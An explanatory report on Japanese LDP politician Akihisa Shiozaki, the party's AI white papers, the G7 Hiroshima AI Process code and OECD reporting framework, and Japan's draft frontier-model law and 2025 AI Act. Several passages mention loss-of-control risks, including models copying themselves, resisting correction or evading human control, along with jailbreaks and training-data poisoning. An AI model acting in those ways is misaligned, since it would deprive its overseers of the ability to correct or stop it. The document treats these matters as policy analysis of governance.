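# Akihisa Shiozaki on frontier AI risk and the Hiroshima AI Process

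## Shiozaki's role in Japanese AI policy and the 2023 white paper

Akihisa Shiozaki is a Japanese lawyer and politician who represents Ehime's first district in the House of Representatives, the lower house of Japan's parliament. He belongs to the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and has helped shape its policy on artificial intelligence since early 2023. That policy deals partly with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and its dangers. One danger is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, as in a cyberattack or a fraud. Disinformation, which is false material spread to deceive, is often a form of misuse. Another danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Shiozaki has also backed the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in May 2023 to agree common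 rules for advanced AI. Much of the written record consists of party documents with many contributors, so it is hard to separate his views from the party's.

Shiozaki came to politics from corporate crisis management. According to WebX's *Akihisa Shiozaki*, a speaker biography for a July 2023 technology conference, that work included the investigations into manipulation of the LIBOR and TIBOR interest rates and a global recall by a Japanese car-parts maker. Shiozaki also represented the former Olympus chief executive who exposed the company's accounting scandal. Shiozaki first worked in government in 2006 and 2007, as a senior policy adviser in the Prime Minister's Office, and in 2021 won the Ehime seat that their father, Yasuhisa Shiozaki, had held. By mid-2023 Shiozaki was secretary general of two LDP project teams, one on AI and one on web3, the blockchain-based version of the internet.

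*Akihisa Shiozaki*, a profile from the McCain Institute, an American policy institute, also lists a post as Parliamentary Vice-Minister of Health, Labour and Welfare. The profile gives no dates for the post, but the July 2023 biography does not list it, so he probably held it after the white paper.

### From party hearings to government policy

An LDP project team is a group within the party that questions outside experts on a subject and drafts proposals for the government, but cannot make law. The AI team, formally the Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs, began work on 3 February 2023 under its chair, Masaaki Taira. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet, reported that the team was created because some in the party feared the government was moving too slowly after ChatGPT. It also reported, citing the newspaper Nikkan Kogyo Shimbun, that politicians were taking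 over the lead on AI strategy from the ministries.

The team worked quickly. The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), the full Japanese draft of the AI White Paper, is dated 30 March and lists seven days of hearings, the last only a week earlier. Speakers included officials, the University of Tokyo AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony's research laboratory, and people from Microsoft Japan and Stability AI. A working group of four lawyers and a McKinsey consultant helped sort the issues and write the text. The file of the party's final summary, *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), is dated 13 April.

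The AI and web3 teams handed their papers to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida on 9 May, according to nishio's *AI web3 White Paper*, a personal website with a machine translation of the party's notice. Taira says there that the party's policy council had approved the AI paper as LDP policy. The government's new AI Strategy Council first met on 11 May. The Cabinet Office's minutes, *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), list Matsuo as chair and Kitano and Atsushi Okada, a lawyer from the party's working group, as members. An interministerial AI Strategy Team had been due to meet on 24 April, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Government Establishes 'AI Strategy Team' to Respond to ChatGPT Spread*.

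This doesn't prove that the white paper produced either body, because ChatGPT had put the ministries under the same pressure as the party. But the overlap in people shows a direct route from the party's hearings to government policymaking. The party itself was confident of its influence. *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), the project team's summary of the Liberal Democratic Party's next white paper, called the 2023 document the "Big Bang" of Japanese AI and counted most of its proposals as done or under way.

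### Why the party wanted a new strategy

Most of the white paper concerns growth and competition. The Liberal Democratic Party presented large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, as a break with earlier technology and a chance for Japan to catch up. Japan ranked 29th of 63 countries in a Swiss business school's ranking of digital competitiveness, and last on the use of data. Chinese authors wrote 45% of the papers at a leading computer-vision conference, American authors 21%, and Japanese authors 1.5%. The United States and Britain had announced large investments in computing. The Japanese government had issued or updated an AI strategy every year since 2019, but for 2023 it planned only a chapter on AI in a broader innovation strategy.

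The 2023 white paper's first proposal was a new national AI strategy with a central body to direct it. The paper was cautious about what models Japan could build alone. It called for companies and researchers to gain experience with the leading foreign models first, while the state kept funding basic research at home. It also proposed opening public data for training, supplying more Japanese-language text to foreign and domestic developers, and sharing publicly supported computing capacity.

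The drafters wanted the government to become an early customer of AI. Pilot projects could include drafting answers for ministers to give in the Diet, checking application forms and answering questions from the public. The drafters also recommended that larger companies and public bodies appoint a chief digital officer, and that schools teach AI literacy and receive guidance on whether pupils may use language models.

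One technical passage shows how strongly the growth agenda shaped the white paper. The drafters cited research in which model performance rose sharply once training used between 10²² and 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and they used this figure to argue for public computing capacity. They did not ask whether such a jump in ability might also call for safety tests.

### The chapter on regulation

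Until then Japan had relied on soft law (guidelines and codes without legal penalties) rather than hard law (binding legislation). *Unpacking Japan’s AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka*, an interview from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, attributes this preference to the difficulty of keeping rules up to date with the technology. The economy ministry confirmed the approach in its governance guidelines of January 2022, according to CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*. Japan had no binding law aimed at AI as such, but existing statutes on medicine, transport and other sectors applied where AI was used in those fields.

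In the white paper's fifth chapter, the Liberal Democratic Party questioned whether this could last. It sorted the risks that foreign lawmakers were discussing into three groups.

| Group | Examples in the draft |
|---|---|
| Human rights, health and safety | Use of AI in crime; exploitation of children or disabled people; state surveillance of citizens; invasion of privacy |
| National security | Military use; cyberattacks; leaks of data and technology abroad; disinformation that threatens security; AI products with spying functions |
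| Interference in democracy | Foreign meddling in elections; falsehoods about history or culture that inflame opinion; deepfakes of politicians or officials; floods of AI-written comments on bills |

In nearly every example on this list, a person, a company or a state misuses AI against somebody. Disinformation gets more space than any other form of misuse, appearing under national security and again, in several versions, under democracy. It is also the most prominent danger in the short versions of the paper. *The AI White Paper* (2023), the Liberal Democratic Party's English summary, mentions only two dangers on its page about why Japan should reconsider its rules, "plausible lies" in the output of language models and the spread of sophisticated fakes. The summary omits cyberattacks, which the full draft raises twice, so a foreign reader would have come away with a narrower idea of the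 party's concerns.

The full draft does not mention loss of control either. The nearest passages concern errors, biased data and those plausible lies, which are problems of reliability rather than of a system resisting correction. Nor did the drafters discuss biological weapons or propose testing powerful models before release. The date alone does not explain these omissions. In *第四次 AIブーム（ChatGPT）による世界の AIガバナンス制度の進化*, a Hitotsubashi University paper from that May, Ichikawa (市川, 2023) observed that unease about artificial general intelligence, AI with human-level ability in all areas, was rising again in public debate. The project team had also spent part of its 3 March hearing on AI risk and governance, with a co-founder of the AI security company Robust Intelligence as the speaker. Its account of risk nevertheless followed the categories that legislators abroad were already using.

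The foreign models were those of the European Union, the United States and China. The Liberal Democratic Party described the EU's draft law as a system of four risk classes with different rules for each. It noted bipartisan work in the United States on bills about human rights and national security, and efforts by the US and the EU to make their rules compatible. China already had binding laws on networks and data and was moving towards strict control of AI.

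The drafters used this comparison to make an argument that was as much commercial as protective. They expected AI products to cross borders increasingly often, and the leading foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other products are built on, came mainly from American and European platforms. Security risks were rising too. If Japan kept a wholly different framework, they reasoned, the risks would eventually outweigh the benefits, and the Japanese AI market could become isolated. This argument does not depend on any particular model being dangerous.

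The proposals were milder than the diagnosis. The party asked the government to study foreign rules and consider measures, including legal regulation, in three fields: serious human rights violations, national security and interference in the democratic process. It did not draft a law, name a regulator or set penalties. It also wanted Japan to use its 2023 G7 presidency to help write international rules.

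The chapter allowed for binding law in a few serious areas but left most of AI to soft law. The drafters warned that hard law alone could not cover a fast-moving technology without gaps, and they wanted guidelines and standards that could change with it. They proposed faster procedures for companies seeking relief from existing rules, and an end to requirements for paper documents or visual inspection that hindered the use of digital tools. They also suggested guidelines for copyright disputes over generative AI.

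The government's first response stayed close to its existing policy. The AI Strategy Council's *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理（要旨）*, a summary of its first survey of the issues, kept the established strategy and principles and added the problems raised by generative AI. According to CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, strong signals of new legislation came in the first half of 2024, beginning with an LDP concept paper on large foundation models.

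### Shiozaki's own words, and the question of authorship

Few of Shiozaki's own statements about AI risk from 2023 are documented. The fullest is an opening address at a business symposium on 13 June, printed in Nikkei's *生成AI日経コンソーシアム始動* (2023). The newspaper's layout does not make it certain who gave the address, but Shiozaki was the only Diet member among the listed speakers, and the remarks are clearly those of a national politician.

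The address was mostly about how Japan could win. Its slogan was "from Sekigahara to Okehazama". Two great armies fought at Sekigahara in 1600, while a small force surprised and beat a much larger one at Okehazama in 1560. Shiozaki argued that Japan should rely on speed, ingenuity and its own advantages. He thought staking everything on a national language model would be dangerous and that partnership with the leading foreign companies made more sense. He argued that even population decline could help, because it would push Japan to find uses for AI before other countries did.

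Shiozaki mentioned risk in the last sentence of the address, where he promised to meet it with "appropriate regulation" while looking for Japan's path to success. He named no specific risks, such as misuse, disinformation or loss of control, although the white paper had discussed the first two at length two months earlier. He acknowledged that the technology was moving too fast for anyone to see even a few years ahead, but gave this as a reason for flexible industrial policy.

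Shiozaki gave a talk with a similar theme that summer. *We won't build the Battleship Yamato anymore*, by nishio, preserves the headline and opening of a CNET Japan report on it. The Yamato was the giant battleship that Japan lost in 1945, and the comparison was a warning against pouring resources into one enormous "Japanese ChatGPT". Shiozaki also outlined the party's proposals and the Hiroshima AI Process. He may well have made other remarks in 2023, for instance in Diet questions, but these two don't show that he had a developed view of catastrophic risk at that time.

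The McCain Institute calls Shiozaki the "lead author" of the white paper. Kwaak (2026), in *Japan not seeking domestic AI replacement of US foundation models*, a report for the regulatory news service MLex, more broadly calls him the "architect" of the party's AI policy. Both descriptions fit his post as secretary general, whose holder usually organises a party team's hearings and steers its drafting.

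Shiozaki's name does not appear in the white paper. The Liberal Democratic Party credited the project team as a whole, named Taira as chair and thanked the working group for its help with the writing. Shiozaki's July 2023 biography from WebX, published only three months after the white paper, gives his title as secretary general but does not mention authorship. *AI White Paper* (Sanbe, 2023), a notice on the website of the lawyer Hiroyuki Sanbe's firm, lists Sanbe as an author and describes the white paper as including the working group's recommendations.

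Sanbe's role matters most for the chapter on regulation. Sanbe briefed the project team on Japanese and foreign AI policy at its first hearing. At the June symposium, as Nikkei reported, Sanbe argued that Japan needed AI laws similar to American and European ones to support exports, investment and mergers. This argument is very close to the white paper's case against a separate Japanese framework, and far more specific than Shiozaki's phrase about appropriate regulation. The similarity does not show that Sanbe wrote the passage, or that Shiozaki disagreed with it. "Lead author" may fairly describe the person who ran the drafting, but it is safest to read the three groups of risk as a party position that Shiozaki helped to produce.

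## The Hiroshima AI Process and Shiozaki's case for it

The 2023 white paper had urged Japan to use its G7 presidency to help write international rules for AI. Seven weeks after the date on the full draft, the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and began that work. On 20 May 2023, they told their ministers to create a Hiroshima AI Process and discuss generative AI within the year. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き*, a guide for companies from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026), reprints the instruction. The leaders listed governance, copyright, transparency, responsible use, and foreign information manipulation, including disinformation, as possible topics, but not weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

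The ministers issued a statement on 7 September. On 30 October the G7 (2023) leaders welcomed two texts for organisations that develop "advanced AI systems", the G7's term for frontier AI, and promised to keep both under review. The International Guiding Principles are eleven short statements of what developers should do, and the Code of Conduct turns them into more detailed actions. The G7's digital ministers endorsed the whole package, the Comprehensive Policy Framework, on 1 December, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. By then it also included principles for everyone who builds or uses AI.

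The G7 also wanted to lead international rule-making while generative AI was spreading quickly in China and elsewhere, Shiraishi (2024) wrote in *広島AIプロセスとは？*, a briefing for the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute. But its members disagreed about the rules, with Europe stressing regulation and Japan putting more weight on developing and using the technology. A voluntary code let them agree on a text without settling that dispute.

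### What Shiozaki contributed

G7 ministers and officials negotiated these texts. Shiozaki, a party legislator, was not one of the negotiators. The McCain Institute credits him with a "central role" in the process but does not describe what he did. His documented contribution is indirect. He was secretary general of the team that proposed using the G7 presidency in this way, and he later explained the process to a business audience. He may also have worked on it privately with ministers or officials, as senior members of a ruling party often do.

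No clause of the Code can be traced to Shiozaki. The Code covers aspects of loss of control that the white paper left out, so that part must have come from elsewhere.

Shiozaki's best-documented remarks on the process date from the New Context Conference in Tokyo in the summer of 2023. Digital Garage organised the event under the theme "Building a New Global Community with Gen AI" and listed him as a guest alongside a Microsoft vice president and Yutaka Matsuo. The short summary of CNET Japan's report on nishio's website describes his remarks only as an overview of the process and the party's proposals. It contains no argument that other countries should adopt the process and does not cover weapons, disinformation or loss of control.

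The white paper does provide a basis for such an argument, though the reasoning is the party's, not Shiozaki's own. The drafters worried, among other things, that separate rules would isolate the Japanese market and that hard law would lag behind the technology. A shared code that the G7 can revise addresses both concerns. A purely Japanese guideline might have had little influence on the foreign companies behind most of the leading models, but the code applies to them directly. It also fits the strategy in Shiozaki's June 2023 address, because a country can help write the rules without building the largest models.

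The Hiroshima AI Process only partly matches the white paper, which also left room for binding law in a few serious areas. The process has produced no binding law.

### The eleven actions

The Code is open to companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups that develop the most advanced systems. They should apply it from design to use, with more effort where the risk is greater. The table summarizes the G7's official text, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*.

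| Action | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Test for risks before and after release, using both internal and independent external testing, and reduce the risks they find |
| 2 | Watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release |
| 3 | Publish each significant new system's capabilities, limits, and appropriate and inappropriate uses |
| 4 | Share information about risks and incidents with industry, governments, researchers and civil society |
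| 5 | Adopt and disclose policies on governance, privacy and risk management |
| 6 | Secure their systems against intruders and insiders |
| 7 | Help users identify AI-generated content, for example with watermarks |
| 8 | Give priority to research and investment that reduce risks |
| 9 | Give priority to systems that address problems such as climate change, health and education |
| 10 | Help develop international technical standards and use them where appropriate |
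| 11 | Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property |

Most of the material on misuse is in the first action. Developers should examine whether a system makes it easier to develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including for non-state groups, and whether it can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The G7 added that such cyber abilities can help defenders, so a developer may have good reason to leave them in. The sixth action is also relevant to misuse because it covers the security of model weights, the numerical values a thief would need to run the model outside the developer's control.

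The preamble comes closer to a prohibition. Under it, organisations should not build or release systems in ways that help terrorists or criminals, or that create "substantial risks" to human rights or to people's safety and security. The G7 did not define "substantial", so each developer decides which risks qualify.

Three of the Code's actions deal with disinformation. Developers should test for it as a threat to democratic values, pay for research against it, and adopt what the G7 calls content authentication and provenance mechanisms. These attach a signal or record to a picture, video or text so that others can check where it came from. The mechanisms are the Code's most practical measure against any of the three dangers, and they address the one the white paper covered at greatest length.

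Loss of control gets much less attention. Among the risks to test for, the G7 listed models "making copies of themselves" or training other models. This is a concern because a copy running on someone else's computers could be beyond its operator's reach, and a model that trains a successor could pass on faults that nobody has noticed. One related entry nearby covers systems that can control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure, and another covers chain reactions that could harm an entire city or community.

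But the Code does not mention systems that resist correction. The G7 also did not ask developers to show that they can shut a model down, or specify a test result that should stop a release. Even so, the clause addressed a form of loss of control in a text that Japan's government had helped negotiate, only seven months after the party's white paper had omitted the subject. No comment by Shiozaki on the clause is documented.

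### A faked speech as an example

Suppose a company is about to release an advanced video model, and someone will later use it to fake a speech in which an election candidate admits to taking bribes.

Before release, the company should test whether the model can be used for disinformation. The Code mentions red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Here they would probably try to produce fake speeches by real politicians. If they succeed, the company should reduce the risk by a method of its choice, which might include blocking requests that name candidates. Where technically feasible, it should also mark the model's videos and try to offer a tool for checking them. The mark should identify the service or model but need not include information about the user. If the forger had not removed the mark, an election official could therefore learn which model made the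 speech without learning who ordered it.

By the time the fake is circulating, the company should already be watching for misuse, and it should act on what it finds. The G7 also encourages it to record the incident and work with others to limit the harm. The company should share relevant information with public authorities "as appropriate", but the Code sets no deadline, so a company could follow its wording and still not contact the authorities until after the vote.

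Public reporting covers the model more than any particular incident. For each significant new release, the company should publish its safety evaluations, its red-teaming results, and the uses for which the model is unsuitable. Voters and journalists could learn from a careful report, months in advance, that the model produces convincing imitations of real people, but not necessarily that a particular speech was fake.

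None of this is enforceable under the Code, which gives no regulator the power to inspect the tests, order a watermark, suspend the model or fine the company. The Code is addressed to developers, so it places no duties on the forger or the platform that spreads the video. National laws on elections or defamation might still apply independently of the Code.

### The reporting framework

The G7 had promised in the Code to develop ways of monitoring it. Under Italy's presidency in 2024, it gave this task to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) describes the monitoring as voluntary and limited to organisations that chose to apply the Code. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part in a trial that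 summer, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a history kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group. The full reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025.

A participating organisation answers 39 questions in seven sections, and the OECD publishes the answers online. As the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications explains, the sections cover:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
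- how it manages them and protects its data and systems
- what it publishes about its advanced systems
- its internal governance and handling of incidents
- content authentication and provenance
- research and investment in safety
- work for wider social benefit

A journalist looking into the faked speech could read the fifth section to see whether the company says it marks its videos.

Seventeen organisations published reports in the first wave, in April 2025, and the total had reached 25 by 1 May 2026. Nine of the 25 were Japanese, including NTT, Fujitsu and SoftBank. Seven were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The other nine included the Indian company Infosys and a South Korean preparatory school. Meta was not among the 25, and only a handful of those that were build frontier models, so the total is a poor measure of how much of frontier AI the framework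 covers.

The OECD analysed the early reports in 2025, relying on what the organisations chose to disclose about themselves. In *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, a press release reposted by the transatlantic chamber of commerce EACCNY, it said that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. These included AI-based tools and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

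Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026. It replaced the open-question format with a mix of multiple-choice and written answers, and the OECD (2026) aimed it particularly at small and medium-sized companies. By the launch, 57 organisations had pledged to take part, but these pledges are not comparable with the 25 published reports. The OECD invited participants to update their reports every year and set 1 September 2026 as the deadline for inclusion in its next analysis.

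### The Friends Group

Japan has also tried to win support for the process beyond the G7. In May 2024 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of 49 countries and regions that support the process's aims. Membership had grown to 66 by March 2026, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs SHIMADA's attendance at the closing ceremony* (2026). The group met in Tokyo that month and announced a plan of voluntary actions for the following year. A parallel Partners' Community for companies, international organisations and civil society had 38 members.

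The growth in membership is the strongest evidence that the process can serve as a global model, since many governments outside the G7 have joined. But a government can join without passing a law or requiring anything of its companies, so the growth is better evidence of the process's diplomatic appeal than of how developers behave.

Japan's leaders have presented the process to these countries mainly as a response to problems with information. GZERO Media's *Japan confronts the "dark side" of AI* reported that at the launch, Kishida called disinformation part of the "dark side of AI". In *Video Message by Prime Minister ISHIBA for the Hiroshima AI Process* (2025), Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba gave information manipulation and leaks of sensitive data as examples of risk. The party's 2023 white paper had a similar emphasis.

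### Criticisms and replies

The most common objection is that the process is voluntary. In June 2025 CAIDP welcomed the first company reports but argued that voluntary commitments would not give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. It urged the G7 to make the principles enforceable law and require the termination of AI systems that evade human control. The termination requirement would fill the gap the Code leaves on loss of control. Despite these criticisms, CAIDP later joined the Partners' Community.

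Defenders of the Code can point to its wording. The G7 offered it as guidance while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed" approaches, and left each jurisdiction free to apply it differently. They can therefore describe the Code as a starting point that countries can build on with their own laws. Habuka and Socol de la Osa likewise saw the framework as a promising sign of international alignment. This defense is reasonable for a text that the G7 finished in five months, but it gets weaker with each year that a government relies on the Code alone.

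Verification is a harder problem, because developers assess themselves and the framework does not require an outside body to check their answers. Publication creates some pressure, since researchers, customers and rivals can compare a company's answers with its conduct. This works tolerably well for watermarks, which outsiders can look for in a finished video, but badly for tests of whether an unreleased model can copy itself, because the public has little evidence beyond the developer's own account.

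Critics also find the process vague. GZERO Media thought Kishida's 2024 announcement was short on detail, and the Code repeatedly uses phrases such as "as appropriate". The OECD's questions have made the commitments more concrete. The multiple-choice answers in version 2.0 should make companies easier to compare, but may also make it easier for a company to tick a box without explaining what it does.

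China's absence is the most serious limit on any claim that the Hiroshima Process is a global model. China is not in the G7, and none of the 25 companies that had reported by May 2026 was Chinese. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* also restricts participation to organisations in eligible jurisdictions, so a company cannot join simply by volunteering.

Masaaki Taira, who chaired the project team when Shiozaki was its secretary general, addressed this problem in a June 2026 speech. The Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age* (2026) summarises the speech. Taira named cyberattacks, biological weapons, the autonomous evolution of AI and loss of human control as risks that no country could manage alone. He warned that rules binding only the West would create an imbalance, and called for governance modelled on the control of nuclear weapons, with China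 taking part. He described the Hiroshima AI Process as one of Japan's contributions to that goal. No comparable statement from Shiozaki is on record.

Japan continues to promote the process. Officials discussed it with South Korea in Seoul on 21 October 2026, according to *日韓、AI協議の2回目をソウルで開催 総務・経産・文科などの関係者も出席* (春夏冬, 2026), and the LDP's 2026 white paper proposes extending it. G7 digital ministers met online the day before the Seoul talks to discuss the security of frontier AI, and the chair's statement raised the option of also setting up a specialist high-level group (春夏冬, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, 2026).

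In November, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi sought international cooperation on AI at a meeting hosted by France (Nippon.com, *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*, 2026). That month, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which has much the same weakness as the Hiroshima Code. The Paris Call promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines or common risk limits (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted to go further, with a global framework backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026), which the Hiroshima AI Process does not have.

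## The 2024 draft law on frontier models and the 2025 Act

The G7 left each country free to apply the Hiroshima texts through legislation or voluntary guidelines. In February 2024, less than three months after ministers endorsed the full framework, advisers to the LDP's AI project team proposed a law for developers of frontier models. The Diet passed an AI law in May 2025, but it omitted the proposal's safety duties and penalties. There is no evidence that Shiozaki helped write the proposal, and the only evidence of his part in the Act is one line in a biography.

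### A proposal from the working group

Four lawyers and a law professor presented their draft Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI to the project team on 16 February 2024. Their slides, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues, 2024), are an outline rather than a finished bill. *Publishing of a working draft* (2024), a law firm newsletter from the Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute, describes the draft as a private proposal by team members, so it was not yet party policy.

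The drafters began with foreign law. The European Union had agreed on fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The United States had proposed reporting rules for cloud companies whose foreign customers train powerful models, with criminal penalties for breaches. China already required safety assessments of some generative AI services. Japan still relied mainly on guidelines, and the drafters described two ways this could go wrong.

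In the first scenario, something goes wrong with an American company's model. The company has been voluntarily giving Japan some information under the Hiroshima AI Process, but in the emergency it deals first with the American and European authorities that have legal powers over it. Japan gets less information, and gets it later, so the damage may spread. In the second scenario, a company from a country outside the process offers a frontier model in Japan, and officials know nothing about its training data or security.

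A CSIS paper argues that the party wanted to avoid criticism for inadequate laws if advanced AI caused trouble somewhere in the world, and not necessarily to reduce risk in Japan. The drafters' comparisons with other countries give that reading some support. But both scenarios also describe a government that cannot find out what a model is or what it has done, a practical problem that the voluntary process Japan had promoted abroad did not solve.

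The law would apply to developers of foundation models above a certain scale and with certain purposes. The state would designate each such developer a "specific AI foundation model developer". According to Atsumi & Sakai, the drafters did not intend to cover small models or startups. They had not decided how to measure scale, though they suggested the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) or the amount of training data. They also had not decided whether companies should notify the state first, whether officials could investigate a company before designating it, or whether the law should cover only models used in services offered in Japan.

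### Seven duties from American promises

Once designated, a developer would have to set up seven safety measures. The drafters took these from the voluntary promises that 15 leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023, and showed the two lists side by side.

| Duty in the Japanese draft | American promise |
|---|---|
| Test safety in especially high-risk areas, both internally and through outsiders | Internal and external red-teaming for misuse, societal risks and national security, including biological and cyber risks |
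| Share risk information with companies and government | Work towards sharing information on safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards |
| Invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights | Invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders |
| Encourage third parties to find and report vulnerabilities | Give third parties incentives to find and report problems |
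| Notify users when generative AI is in use | Use watermarks or provenance records for AI-made sound and images |
| Publish a model's capabilities and limits | Publish capabilities, limits, suitable and unsuitable uses, and societal risks |
| Promote research on AI's risks to society | Give priority to such research, including on bias and privacy |

The companies had made an eighth promise, to build frontier AI that helps with society's greatest challenges. The drafters left it out.

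The Japanese duties are shorter and vaguer than the promises they are based on. For example, the American text names biological and cyber risks, while the Japanese duty refers only to high-risk areas. The vagueness was partly deliberate, because the drafters proposed co-regulation, in which the state sets general duties in law and companies or industry bodies write the detailed standards. Japan already regulated large digital platforms this way. Co-regulation would let the standards change with the technology, but would also give the regulated companies a large say in how much testing was enough.

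None of the seven duties mentions loss of control. The closest American wording, on "dangerous or emergent capabilities", became "risk information" in the Japanese version. The draft also omits the Hiroshima Code's clause on models that copy themselves, though the detailed standards could still have included that ability as a high-risk area.

Each developer would report regularly on its compliance, either to the state or to a body such as Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which develops ways to evaluate AI safety. The state would review the reports and publish its findings, and it could require corrections. After an incident or a breach of duty, officials could demand further information and inspect the developer's premises. A developer that failed to report or to obey an order could face a fine or criminal penalties, in amounts still to be decided.

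These powers would have added the outside checks that the Hiroshima reporting framework lacks, but developers would not have needed permission to release a model. Atsumi & Sakai noted that, unlike the EU, the drafters did not plan to immediately ban particular models or services because of their content.

### The 2024 white paper

The project team took up the proposal in its second AI white paper on 11 April 2024. The Liberal Democratic Party attached the outline as an annex and asked the government to create the minimum necessary legal framework for models that posed extremely large risks. Guidelines would remain the basis of Japanese policy for everything else. The party asked the government to work out which models and duties the law should cover, taking account of foreign rules and discussions in the Hiroshima AI Process. It also asked the government to consider whether laws on medicine,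 finance and self-driving vehicles needed revision.

Its list of dangers added several to the one from 2023: "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), the poisoning of training data, job losses and dependence on AI. It also raised loss of control, which the first white paper had left out. The drafters wrote that experts were already warning of a future in which humans could not control artificial general intelligence, with destructive results.

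Five weeks earlier, the project team had heard from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher known for such warnings. Whatever its source, the passage is only one sentence long, and the party proposed no measure specifically for loss of control. Its closest proposals were general, such as more research on AI safety and a legal framework for the riskiest models.

By contrast, AI-made false information got a section of its own. The drafters were worried about elections, since many countries were voting that year, and about disasters, when a false report can cost lives. They asked for:

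- faster removal of illegal content from online platforms, including videos that impersonate real people, and more openness about how platforms handle it
- a comprehensive government plan by the summer, with new law as an option
- tools to identify AI-made pictures and videos
- fact-checking, and education for people of all ages
- a Japanese version of the agreement that 20 global companies had made in Munich that February to combat deceptive AI in elections

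These proposals went further than the Hiroshima Code because the party also wanted action from the platforms that spread a fake. In the earlier example of the faked election speech, a platform might have to take the video down.

The party also wanted AISI to study red-teaming methods and the possible role of outside auditors. It called for enough money and staff to do this, and for a network linking AISI with similar institutes abroad.

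### Shiozaki's part in the 2024 texts

Shiozaki is not one of the five people who wrote the draft law, and the white paper's record of the February meeting lists only those five as presenters. The white paper is a collective document. The McCain Institute calls him the lead author of the 2023 paper but does not mention the 2024 one. He probably held the health ministry post around this time, and Japanese politicians usually hand over their party roles when they join the government. He may still have advised former colleagues, but there is no evidence that he did.

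There is also no documented statement by Shiozaki on the draft law or the warning about loss of control. It is safest to say only that both texts came from a team he had helped run the year before.

### Why Japan moved to a lighter law

For a few months the government seemed likely to follow the party. In May 2024 its AI strategy team recommended new rules for large foundation models, according to CSIS. A government study group on AI legislation began work on 2 August and published a draft report on 26 December, according to Fukuoka (2025) in *AI新法を読み解く*, a newsletter from the law firm Nishimura & Asahi. The final version of 4 February 2025 favoured existing laws and voluntary action by companies, though the group also proposed a law without sanctions.

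Meanwhile, Donald Trump won the American election and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. European leaders had begun to worry that their rules would hold back innovation. The Japanese case for a binding law had rested largely on keeping up with the United States and Europe, so it weakened when they became less eager to regulate.

At home, the LDP lost its majority in the October 2024 election, which made an ambitious bill harder to pass. Hiroki Habuka, who wrote the CSIS analysis, pointed to a technical difficulty as well, the limits of existing methods for assessing the safety of advanced models. A duty to test is hard to enforce when experts cannot agree on what counts as a satisfactory result. The study group also rejected rules that applied only to large models, and wanted any future regulation to be based on actual risk instead of size.

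The change does not seem to have come from replacing the experts. The minutes of the February meeting, 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), list Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai, three of the five people who wrote the 2024 draft, among those present. They had not necessarily changed their minds, since panel members can accept a compromise they would not have chosen.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with a cheap and capable model. The model's relatively small size supported the study group's doubts about regulating by scale, but the model also resembled the drafters' second scenario, a powerful model from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process. Japan's government warned ministries about data stored in China but placed no specific restrictions on private users. Prime Minister Ishiba promised a law under which officials would give guidance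 first and take stronger measures if that failed.

### The AI Promotion Act

The cabinet submitted its bill on 28 February 2025, and the Diet passed it on 28 May. The Cabinet Office justified the bill on the grounds that Japan was falling behind in AI and that the public was uneasy about it. Japan had about $0.7 billion of private investment in AI in 2023, against $67.2 billion in the United States, and only 9% of individuals used generative AI. In a survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use, and 77% thought AI needed regulation, a higher share than in the United States, Germany or China.

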